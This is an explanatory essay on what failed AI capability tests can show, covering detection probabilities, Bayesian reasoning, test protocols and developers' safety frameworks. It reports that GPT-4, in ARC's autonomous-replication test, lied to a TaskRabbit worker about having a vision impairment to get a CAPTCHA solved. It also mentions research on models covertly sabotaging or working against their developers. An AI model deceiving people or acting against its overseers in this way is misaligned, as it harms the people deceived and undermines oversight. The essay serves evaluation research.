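# Fixing AI capability tests in advance, and what a negative result then shows

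## What does a negative result in an AI capability evaluation claim?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. Developers, outside testing organisations and governments run these tests to learn, before a system reaches the public, whether it can do things such as write working cyberattacks or help a novice build a biological weapon. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, treat a success as conclusive evidence that the system can do at least that much.

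A negative result, in which the system does not show the ability or stays below a set level, is harder to interpret. Developers and regulators would often like to treat it as a rule-out, meaning a conclusion that the ability is absent or too weak to matter. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how the evaluators ran the test and on what they mean by "the model failed", a phrase people use for several quite different claims.

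### A software task as an example

Suppose evaluators run an ordinary test in which an AI system has two hours to repair a bug in a small web application. The system can read and edit files and run commands. At the end, a script runs forty hidden checks on the application, and the attempt counts as a success only if all forty pass. Because the system's behaviour varies between runs, the evaluators repeat the test ten times from the same starting point.

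The model in this test is the trained neural network, which by itself only turns text into more text. The software around it, the harness (also called a scaffold), passes the model's output to the computer as commands, feeds back the results, keeps a memory of earlier steps and supplies standing instructions. The model and harness together make an agent. Evaluators test the agent but usually report the result as a fact about the model, which causes a good deal of confusion.

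Before the ten runs that count, the evaluators normally spend some time on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. They might reword the instructions, add a tool, allow more computation, or train the model further on similar tasks (fine-tuning). They may also have a threshold in mind, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has said that something must change. The protocol is the full written plan of the test. It sets out the exact claim under test, the elicitation, the number of trials, the scoring, and the rule that turns scores into a decision. Evaluators can preregister the protocol by filing it with a third party before they see any results.

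### Four readings of "the model failed"

Suppose that all ten runs fail. Someone who then reports that the model failed could mean any of the following:

1. The agent failed in these ten runs.
2. The agent fails at this task under this setup.
3. The model cannot do this task under any feasible setup.
4. The model cannot cause the harm that the task stands for.

The evaluators need only a record of the runs and a working scoring script to say that the agent failed in these runs. Even then they could be wrong, because one of the forty checks might reject a correct repair, or the command line might have crashed in run three. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI, says that evaluation teams should have the engineering support to check results for software bugs and refusals that make a model seem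 less able than it is.

The claim that the agent fails under this setup extends to runs that nobody carried out. Ten failures are weak evidence for it, because an agent that succeeds one time in twenty will still fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. Evaluators therefore need enough runs to rule out any success rate that would worry them. The claim holds only for the same version of the model with the same harness, instructions and time limit.

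The claim that the model cannot do the task under any feasible setup is about the model rather than the agent, and it covers harnesses that nobody has written yet. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, think that evaluations cannot support this claim because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. Their main example is a model that exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities in one test and 71% when other researchers gave it a better harness.

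What a negative result claims depends heavily on what counts as "feasible", though. Barnett and Thiergart grant that if the worry is misuse, evaluators need to consider only what a human attacker could get out of the model. Under a similar standard in the EU Code, elicitation should at least match what the relevant attackers could do, and also match the tools and harness with which people will use the model in practice. This standard is much easier to meet for a lone amateur than for a state intelligence service, and Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably outdo the amateur but might not match the intelligence service. They also point out that considering only human attackers is not enough when an AI system acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester had found.

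The claim that the model cannot cause the harm is partly a claim about the world. Nobody tests for biological weapons by having a novice make one. Evaluators use tasks that stand in for some part of the danger, and the step from task to danger needs an argument of its own. An industry report, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), describes three common ways of making that argument:

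- In a relative assessment, the developer shows that a new model scores consistently lower on, say, biology benchmarks than an older model that it already considers safe. The conclusion is then only as good as the earlier judgement about the older model.
- In a bottleneck assessment, experts name a skill whose absence currently stops would-be attackers, such as hands-on laboratory work, and the developer shows that the model cannot supply it. If attackers have some way around the bottleneck, the model's failure tells us very little.
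- In a threat simulation, novices work through a long stretch of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and the evaluators compare how often each group succeeds. This avoids having to assume that any particular skill is the bottleneck, but it still covers only scenarios that somebody thought of.

Of the four claims, the claim that a model cannot cause the harm needs the most evidence. Someone who infers this from a failed task needs to show that the model cannot do the task, and also that nobody could use it to cause the harm by another route. A model that can do the task might still be unable to cause the harm, for instance because its user has no laboratory, but someone arguing from the failed task cannot rely on that.

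### The GPT-4 autonomy test of 2023

An early public case shows how easily a report can shift from one of these claims to another. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, described a test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluations team later became the independent evaluator METR. ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, meaning acquire resources and keep copies of itself running without human help.

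ARC built a simple harness, a loop that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. It then investigated whether this program could earn money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust if it ran on a rented cloud server with a little money and an account with a language model service. ARC also tried smaller tasks, including a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiring people through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. GPT-4 managed some parts of this. In the best-known episode, it told a TaskRabbit worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) for it. ARC found the versions it tested "ineffective" at the replication task as a whole.

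The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI disclosed their limits. ARC could not fine-tune the model, and fine-tuning might have changed the result. ARC also did not have the version that OpenAI eventually released, which could take in more text at once and in some cases solved problems better. Both improvements were relevant to weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning "before a reliable judgement" was possible.

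This evidence shows that early versions of GPT-4 failed under one simple setup. In the introduction to the same document, however, OpenAI reported ARC's conclusion that "the current model is probably not yet capable" of autonomous replication. This is a claim about what the model can do, with no mention of setup, and if "the current model" means the one OpenAI released, ARC had never tested it. The claim may well have been true, and "probably" fairly marks it as uncertain. But ARC's experiments were not enough to establish it, as OpenAI more or less admits in its own list of next steps.

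Agents have become much more capable since then. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

### Why a negative result permits release

That judgement about Astra had consequences because OpenAI had tied it to a threshold. Several developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have published safety frameworks that name dangerous abilities in advance and describe what the developer will do if a model has one. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity, which meant stronger safeguards for its release. Such safeguards use extra compute. Two weeks earlier, when Astra was still only approaching the Critical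 level, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

A finding of "below the threshold" spares a developer this expense. Under Anthropic's May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, the company could deploy a model with its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic had to put stronger safeguards in place before deploying it.

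Anthropic (2026) determined in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold for AI research, roughly the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, so as not to rely on that judgement alone.

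The current version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), ties decisions less closely to tests. It still has capability thresholds, but Anthropic concedes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed one. The company instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, and acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Negative results remain part of such arguments, but Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which ones would be enough.

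The arrangement has legal backing in the European Union, where following the Code of Practice is one way for developers to comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission was to begin enforcing them a year later. Developers who sign the Code define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. They may release the model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold or restrict it, add safeguards, and assess it again.

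The Code also requires a safety margin, partly to allow for under-elicitation, when a model scores lower than it could because the testers' efforts fell short. Developers choose the tiers themselves, which is an obvious weakness. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that they at least have to choose them beforehand, so that they cannot adjust their tolerance when a release is close.

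A negative result can also reduce later testing. Under the European Commission's text, a developer need not bring in outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already accepted. To qualify, the model must score no more than negligibly higher than the accepted one on a set of light-weight benchmarks, and the developer must have no other reason to expect materially more risk.

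### Who runs the tests, and with what access

Developers test their own models, so a negative result often comes from the party with the most to gain from it. Outside testers include METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Some governments also have testing institutes. The best known is probably the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has hired technical experts from the leading companies but has no regulation to enforce.

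What outside testers can conclude depends heavily on how much time and access developers give them. Testers who have only a few days will make fewer runs and try fewer harnesses. If they cannot fine-tune the model, as ARC could not, they will struggle to draw conclusions about setups they did not try. If they can use only a version trained to refuse dangerous requests, they may mistake a refusal for an inability. Apparently to address these problems, the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and, where appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safety measures, its written reasoning and its internal workings.

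Practice has often fallen short of this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the leading companies committed in September 2026 to giving outsiders much more access to training, evaluation and deployment, similar to what employees have.

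OpenAI signed its first agreements of this kind in November, with Apollo, METR and two other organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed them but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. These first assessments mostly cover alignment and safeguards, so they will provide little evidence about whether a model lacks a dangerous ability.

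## When is a failed test evidence that an ability is absent?

A failed test is good evidence that an ability is absent only if a system with the ability would probably have passed. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the detection probability, the chance that the test would reveal the ability if the system had it. Evaluators often report failures without giving this probability, so readers cannot tell how much less they should worry about the model.

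### What one failure does to the odds

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a failure should count. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of the ability after a failure = odds before × (chance of failure with the ability ÷ chance of failure without it)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. If failure is equally likely with and without the ability, the ratio is 1 and the odds that the ability is present do not change. A failure lowers those odds only to the extent that it is more likely without the ability than with it.

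Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a new model can exploit a certain kind of security hole, which makes the odds 3 to 7. The model fails their test, and they truthfully report the failure. How much this should lower their estimate depends on the test's detection probability. Assume the test has no false positives, so a model without the ability always fails. If the detection probability is 90%, a model with the ability fails 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.1, the odds drop to 0.3 to 7, and the evaluators should now put the probability at about 4%. If the detection probability is only 20%, the likelihood ratio is 0.8, the odds drop to 2.4 to 7, and the probability is still about 26%.

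A failed test is weaker evidence that an ability is absent if the test also produces false positives. A model might pass without the ability because it saw the answer in training, or because the scoring script accepts exploits that don't work. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a testing campaign that elicits harmful behaviour from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 85% of the time. If this campaign finds no harmful behaviour, a 30% suspicion that the model is dangerous falls only to about 22%, even though the detection probability is as high as in the good test above. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, therefore objects to reports that give only the attack success rate.

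Altman and Bland (1995) described the same problem in medicine in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, complaining that doctors called clinical trials "negative" when the trials were simply too small. One trial compared the drug octreotide with an older treatment for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. With so few patients, the trial had a 5% chance of a statistically significant result if a worthwhile difference existed and, by the usual convention, about the same chance if the treatments were equally good. A non-significant result was therefore about equally likely in either case, which means a likelihood ratio close to 1, yet the researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

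Even many trials that find no significant effect may not show that the effect is absent if each trial is weak. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks found a significant benefit, but all the trials pooled together showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland think the inconclusive results long delayed recognition of the treatment.

The title of their article is a good warning about weak tests, but it is false as a general rule. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan in *Philosophical Studies* in 2009, using likelihood ratios. One of his examples is the search for fossils intermediate between two living species. If finding such a fossil would support the view that the species share an ancestor, then failing to find one must count against that view at least slightly. That evidence may be extremely weak, because few animals leave fossils and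 palaeontologists have dug up very little of the ground.

The exception is what Sober calls an observation selection effect, where the method of observing determines what the observer can see. If someone fishes a lake with a net that lets small fish through, catching only large fish is no evidence that the lake has no small ones. Evaluators face a similar problem if they test a model's knowledge of pathogens after its developer has trained it to refuse every question on the subject. The model would refuse whether or not it knew the answers, so the detection probability is zero.

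### What a second failure adds

Whether running a second test helps depends on why the first one can miss an ability. If the earlier test with a 90% detection probability misses purely by chance, a model with the ability fails twice only one time in a hundred, and a second failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 4% to about 0.4%.

Now suppose that all the misses come from a flaw that both tests share. For example, there might be a 10% chance that the harness cuts off long outputs, so that no model could pass. After one failure, either the model lacks the ability or the harness is broken. The next test will also fail in both cases, so a second failure adds no evidence that the ability is absent. The table also covers an intermediate case, where a shared flaw causes half of the misses and chance causes the rest.

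| Why the test misses | After one failure | After two | After very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 4.1% | 0.4% | close to 0% |
| Half chance, half shared flaw | 4.1% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Shared flaw alone | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.1% |

Evaluators who suspect a shared flaw will learn more from changing the harness than from running the old one a hundred more times. They can also easily count one trial as many. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial has to start over with nothing carried over from the first. Kaur suggests using a different operator or random seed, although neither would help with a broken harness.

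A failure should also make evaluators more suspicious of the test, especially if they expected the model to pass. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the harness is broken and a 30% chance that the model has the ability. One failure then raises the probability that the harness is broken to about 14%. If the evaluators had instead been 90% sure that the model had the ability, the same failure would raise it to about 53%, and it would be sensible to look for a bug.

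### Arguing for a detection probability

Estimating a test's detection probability requires evidence beyond the failure itself, because a failed run may look the same whether the model lacked the ability or the test couldn't detect it. The search for Air France Flight 447 shows how to build an argument from such evidence and how that argument can go wrong.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. Its two flight recorders carried beacons that should have given off a sound signal under water, but two ships searched for the signal for 31 days without detecting it. Later sonar searches elsewhere also failed. In 2010 the French accident investigators asked a team of analysts to work out where the wreck was likely to be, given the failed searches. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe the analysis in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*.

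They divided the probability over 75,000 possible locations, and for each one estimated the chance that the earlier searches would have found a wreck there. They then applied Bayes' theorem, so that a location lost probability in proportion to how well the ships and aircraft had searched it. For the beacons, they built up the detection probability in steps:

- They calculated from the loudness of the beacons and the loss of sound in water that the ships had at least a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres. They also refused to go above 90%, because manufacturers' and operators' estimates tend to be optimistic.
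- From earlier crashes, they estimated that a single beacon had an 80% chance of surviving.
- If the two beacons survived or broke independently of each other, the chance of hearing at least one was 92%. If they always survived or broke together, it was only 72%.
- The analysts thought that the beacons would probably share the same fate, gave that possibility three quarters of the weight, and arrived at 77%.

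This careful analysis still pointed away from the wreck, because both beacons had apparently failed and the aircraft lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. The analysts doubted the beacons, so they drew a second map assuming that neither had worked. In April 2011, after one week, searchers found the wreck in a high-probability area of that map. A detection probability of 100% would have permanently set the probability that the wreck was in the covered area to zero. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) notes that searchers who believed detection was certain would never have found the aircraft.

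The analysts also allowed for unknown flaws in the search. Search aircraft had seen no debris for almost six days after the crash, which seemed very unlikely if the search had worked as the analysts assumed. They therefore gave a 70% probability to the search having been useless for some unknown reason. This figure was a guess, but omitting it would have amounted to assuming that the probability was zero.

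An evaluator can reason in the same way about an AI system, by asking how likely it is that the harness works, that the elicitation is good enough, and that the scoring script recognises a success. The most direct evidence comes from running the same test on a positive control, a system known to have the ability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never publish how often their tests detect the ability, and thinks that without this figure "a null result cannot be weighed at all". That is probably too strict. Stone and colleagues could not crash aircraft on purpose to measure how often searchers found them, but their rough estimates were still far better than none. A reader still needs some estimate of the detection rate, with reasons for it.

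Nobody can estimate the detection probability of an unspecified test. Suppose a team spends two weeks trying things on a model without success and reports that the model seems unable to do the task. To judge this result, a reader would have to know what the team would have done with a model that had the ability. They might have given up the day before finding the right prompt, or dismissed a partial success as a fluke. Because the team had no rule for when to stop or what to count, there is no definite procedure whose success rate anyone could estimate. Even a written plan loses some of its value if the testers depart from it. Rubin (2025) argues that deviations from a preregistered plan raise the rate of false positives by an unknown amount, and so reduce by an unknown amount what the test can support. Rubin is concerned with false positives, but the same reasoning applies to misses.

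### Probable claims and well-tested claims

The calculations so far began with a 30% prior (the probability before the test), and someone has to supply that figure. A developer who starts at 5% and runs the poor test, with its 20% detection probability, ends up at 4% after a negative result, the same figure that evaluators who started at 30% reached after a good test. The developer's final figure is low almost entirely because the prior was low.

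The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo distinguishes between a claim that is probable and a claim that someone has tested well. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) sets two requirements for data to support a claim, and says that a claim that meets both has passed a severe test. The data must agree with the claim, and if the claim were false, it would very probably not have passed so well. Here the claim is that the model lacks the ability, so the second requirement amounts to a high detection probability, which the developer's poor test does not have.

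Mayo and the Bayesians thus agree on what evaluators should try to measure, but not on how to use it. Mayo does not want to assign probabilities to claims, which avoids arguments about the prior. But somebody still has to decide whether to release the model, and severity alone is not enough for that. If there was good reason to be 90% sure that a model had an ability, there would still be a 47% chance that it had the ability after it failed the good test. A sensible compromise is for evaluators to publish the detection probability separately, so that readers can combine it with their own priors.

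Mayo also warns against comparing a claim with only one rival. A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, and so favours the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white, but it hardly tests the 90% figure. Evaluators of AI capabilities can make the same mistake. In the bug-repair example, ten runs have a 99.9% probability of detecting the ability in an agent that succeeds half the time, but only a 40% probability in one that succeeds one time in twenty. Ten failures are therefore strong evidence against the higher success rate and much weaker evidence against the lower one. Evaluators who quote a single detection probability need to say which success rate it assumes.

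A result too weak to support one claim may still support a more modest one. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) illustrates this with an imaginary optimist called Ms Rosy. A hundred measurements, perhaps of lead in blood, average 12.3. This is not significantly above the safe level of 12, so Ms Rosy concludes that the true average is no higher than 12.1. But if it were 12.1, the measurements would have averaged more than 12.3 only 16% of the time, so her claim has passed a very weak test. The claim that the true average is no higher than 13 has passed an extremely severe test, because if it were 13, the measurements would almost certainly have averaged more than 12.3.

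### The objection that only success is a proof

Some critics think that no amount of failure can establish that a model lacks an ability. One success shows that at least one prompt and harness will get the model to do the task. To prove that none will, evaluators would have to try every possible prompt, and there are far too many. Barnett and Thiergart hold a similar view.

This is logically correct but less damaging than it sounds, because the size of the space matters much less than how well the testers search it. Nearly all possible prompts are gibberish or trivial rewordings of one another, and no competent tester would bother with them. If one in fifty serious, independent attempts would succeed, then 150 such attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, however many prompts exist. Evaluators have to justify the assumed success rate of one in fifty.

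Would-be attackers have to search the same space of methods as testers. To be useful, a claim that an ability is absent should therefore have limits, for example that nobody with a month, a given budget and publicly known methods could get the model to do the task more than 2% of the time. Testers who fail despite having more time and better access than the attackers have real evidence for such a claim.

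Ruling out an ability is also a matter of degree, and how certain a developer needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. According to Kaur, if releasing a dangerous model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should release only when the odds that the model is dangerous are 1 to 100 or lower. In the 30% example, one failure on the good test does not lower the odds that far. Two failures do if the misses are due to chance alone, but if a shared flaw accounts for even half of the misses, no number of failures will.

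Real arguments have many steps, and doubt about each step adds to doubt about the conclusion. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe). The case rested on a model's inability to help with cyberattacks, and the part they examined had seven necessary components. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component, assuming the components were independent. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could reach that level. They suggest that a developer might do better to make a weaker claim with more confidence, for instance that the chance of damage above a stated sum is below a stated figure.

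The objection still holds for claims without the bounds. Kaur calculates that, however many prompts the testers try, a failed test has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for the claim that no elicitation could make a model produce some rare harmful output.

Bounded claims can also become false or irrelevant. After release, millions of people may use a model that a small team tested. If one serious attempt in 10,000 works, a team that makes 1,000 attempts will most likely see no successes, while users who make a million will succeed about a hundred times. Someone may also invent a better harness the following month. If the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) leak, attackers can fine-tune the model themselves, and, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, evaluators then lose the advantage their argument relied on.

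A failed test is still hardest to interpret when the system acts on its own. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model which narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skill from information it finds while working. Fine-tuning can bring out a hidden ability if the testers have examples to train on, but they have none for an ability no human has, such as finding a kind of security hole nobody knows about. They would also struggle to find a positive control for such an ability, so any detection probability they gave would be largely a guess.

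## What must the tested statement say?

Suppose a developer reports that its new model cannot do long software projects unaided. People would disagree about which results refute this, so evaluators first have to turn it into a measured statement, the exact claim they want the test to support or refute. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, partly because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards.

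### Building the statement

The developer must first say which model it tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of academic papers and found that some from 2025 and 2026 still identify the tested model only as "ChatGPT". That name has covered GPT-3.5 and several much stronger models, so a reader could attribute a failure to any of them. Even an exact version number may not be enough, because companies that host the same model sometimes compress it or limit how much text it can take in.

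"Unaided" is also ambiguous. It presumably excludes human hints, but it might or might not exclude a web browser or a harness that runs several copies of the model at once. A forum post, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, highlights a result from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In one experimental harness, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up on a task where Anthropic equated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. If the statement doesn't specify the harness, readers will disagree about whether the result describes the model in everyday use or only in one unusual setup.

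The developer must also say how far testers may modify the model. Suppose the model fails every project as released but completes a fifth of them after a week of fine-tuning. Both "it can" and "it cannot" are fair descriptions of this result. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out a standard form for arguing that a system is too weak to be dangerous, and that form requires the model to fail even after developers have fine-tuned it for the task. This standard is right if outsiders will be able to download the weights, but stricter than necessary if they can only send the model messages and the developer keeps the weights secure.

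Evaluators measure a model's work in tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which had reported "a 1M token limit" for one test when the budget was unlimited. A model that fails with a million tokens may have run out, whereas more tokens would probably not have helped a model that fails with no limit. The same applies to time limits.

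"Long software projects" could mean repairing a large existing program or building a new one from a description, and a model may be much better at one than the other. The statement therefore needs to specify a task population, the set of tasks from which the evaluators draw their sample. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model which answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real attacks do not come from the set. A benchmark's name can also leave the population unclear. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces a reported score of 99.4% for GPT-5 "on MATH", a well-known collection of problems, to one part of a smaller benchmark called MATH-500.

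The success criterion must specify what counts as a finished project and how many attempts the model gets. In Barnett and Thiergart's example of the better harness, the model scored 71% with a single attempt and 100% with several. The gap can be large for any unreliable agent. One that succeeds a fifth of the time on every task scores 20% on single attempts and 67% if one success in five tries is enough.

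Saying that an agent "cannot" do a task leaves out how often it succeeds. An agent that completes three projects out of sixty is useless to an employer who needs each one done, but the same result shows that it can do the job for someone who can run it a hundred times and keep whichever copy works.

Evaluators also need a confidence level, because a score of 0% could come from 20 failed runs or 200. At 95% confidence, 20 failures rule out only success rates above about 14%, while 200 rule out rates above about 1.5%. These figures assume independent runs on projects drawn at random from the population, and they do not account for the possibility that the evaluators chose the wrong population.

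Finally, the developer wants to rely on the result after the test is over. If the system fails the test in June, the developer could claim only that it failed then, or could predict that it will still fail over the following year, when users will have better harnesses. The argument in *Safety Cases* requires the system to stay incapable throughout its deployment, even as it learns or people modify it. Nobody can test that in advance, so the developer has to leave a margin for improvement and say when the claim expires.

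With all of this added, the claim might read:

> Version 2.1 of the model, fine-tuned only to remove its refusals, completes fewer than 10% of a fixed set of 400 projects, each of which took experienced programmers 40 to 160 hours. It works in harness H, with a command line and web access but no human help, and gets one attempt at each project, limited to 50 million tokens and 48 hours. A project is complete if it passes all its hidden checks. The evaluators are 95% confident that the completion rate is below 10%. The developer will rely on this statement for six months, or until someone publishes a harness that does better on these projects.

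A test could refute this claim. The claim is also much narrower than what the developer first said, and hardly anyone is worried about those 400 projects in themselves.

### From the simpler task to the threat

To get from the projects to something that matters, developers usually argue as follows:

1. Any system able to do the dangerous thing could do this simpler task.
2. The model cannot do the simpler task.
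3. Therefore the model cannot do the dangerous thing.

The logic is fine, but the test provides no evidence that the dangerous thing requires the simpler task.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through such an argument for cyberattacks. They start with the easiest attack that would still be serious, for example someone with technical skills but no security training using the model to find and exploit holes in critical infrastructure. The simpler tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, where the player must find a string of text hidden in a computer system. To set the pass mark, evaluators would ideally measure how well non-experts and apprentice security workers do with only an internet search. If the model cannot raise a non-expert to the apprentice's level, the developer concludes that it is no danger in this scenario. Goemans and colleagues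 then apply the simpler-task argument again to infer that harder attacks are unlikely to be a worry either.

A model might be able to do the dangerous thing without being able to do the simpler task. People usually need the simpler skill first. Someone who can break into a power company's network can almost certainly solve beginners' exercises, having probably learned on them, but a model need not acquire its abilities in that order. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that humans miss. Such a model might still fail a test of laboratory methods that any competent virologist would pass. A model that fails the simpler task when working alone could also be dangerous when used by someone who has the one skill it lacks.

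How serious this problem is depends on the task. To copy itself onto a rented server, a system must be able to send commands to a server, whatever its other abilities, so failing a test of that step would be quite good evidence that it can't copy itself this way. Failing an exam on network security would be weaker evidence that a system can't carry out attacks, because although people who can carry them out tend to pass such exams, an attack doesn't require passing one. Goemans and colleagues accept both sorts of task, provided that the second sort strongly predicts success at something essential.

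*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring how well such predictions work. Researchers would score safe tasks for their similarity to one another, then check how well performance on one predicts performance on similar ones before extending the results to dissimilar, dangerous tasks. The paper's example of a sufficient standard is an R² above 0.25 on new data, which means the predictions explain more than a quarter of the variance. This seems too low to rule out a dangerous capability, because a test could meet it and still miss many models that fail the safe task but can do the dangerous one.

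Anthropic used an argument of this kind in its February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company reasoned that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating any kind of research and development because it could not easily do the jobs of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. Most research is plausibly harder to automate than a junior job at an AI company, but a model that is bad at some of a junior researcher's many tasks might still automate a narrow field in which results are easy to check.

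### What happens when the model passes

The argument stops working once the model can do the simpler task. Evaluators call a test saturated when the best systems nearly always pass it, and a saturated test can no longer rule anything out. METR notes that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, and that the company's conclusion about Opus 4.6 therefore rested mainly on a staff survey.

Saturating a test does not show that a model is dangerous, because models that are not dangerous may also do well on it. Anthropic faced this problem when it tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. On a test of running influence campaigns, the model scored in the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic noted that the test appeared to be saturated and relied on simulation. The score therefore does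 not show whether the model could manipulate real people on that scale.

A developer in this position can look for a harder task, but the task must still be easier than the dangerous activity itself. Otherwise, a model might fail the task and be dangerous anyway. As models improve, it becomes harder to find a task that they fail but that is easier than the dangerous activity, so this argument tends to become unavailable when the developer would most like to use it. The developer then needs a different argument, for instance that its safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model is capable of causing it.

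### The Frontier Lag audit

Most published studies fall well short of a measured statement. Gringras and Salahshoor tried to find out how far short in an audit first posted in May 2026 and revised in September. They had already registered their hypotheses and analysis plan on the Open Science Framework, a public register, and had named some results that would count against their hypotheses. For example, it would count against them if at least half of the abstracts on reasoning models, which can work through a problem in writing before they answer, disclosed whether this reasoning mode was on.

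The researchers searched an academic database for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, and got 112,303 results. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task and gave a numerical result. Medicine was the largest field. Two people also coded a sample by hand so that the researchers could estimate and correct the language model's errors.

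One analysis compared the best model tested in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. In the median paper, the tested model was 10.45 points behind, which is roughly 30% more than the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. The median gap widened by about four points a year.

The size of this gap is uncertain because most papers do not give the dates of their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor also concede that some gap was almost inevitable, since researchers can rarely test anything better than the best model on the market.

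The more telling results are about what papers leave out. Gringras and Salahshoor could get the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and among those they found the following:

| What the paper should state | Share of relevant papers that state it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| When the tests took place | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
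| Every setting that applied to the model | 1.2% |

Only 2.2% of the abstracts on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was turned on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general. That estimate would be 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on which of the two human coders' judgements were used. The odds of such a conclusion rose by 23% with each year of publication.

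These omissions matter because small losses can multiply. If nine settings each reduce a model's performance by a tenth, independently of one another, only 39% of it is left. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with a software benchmark, on which nine downgrades reduce a score from 80.8% to 9.9%. Their illustration is weak evidence for the size of the effect because they had direct measurements for only three of the downgrades, and each of those also involved a switch to an older model.

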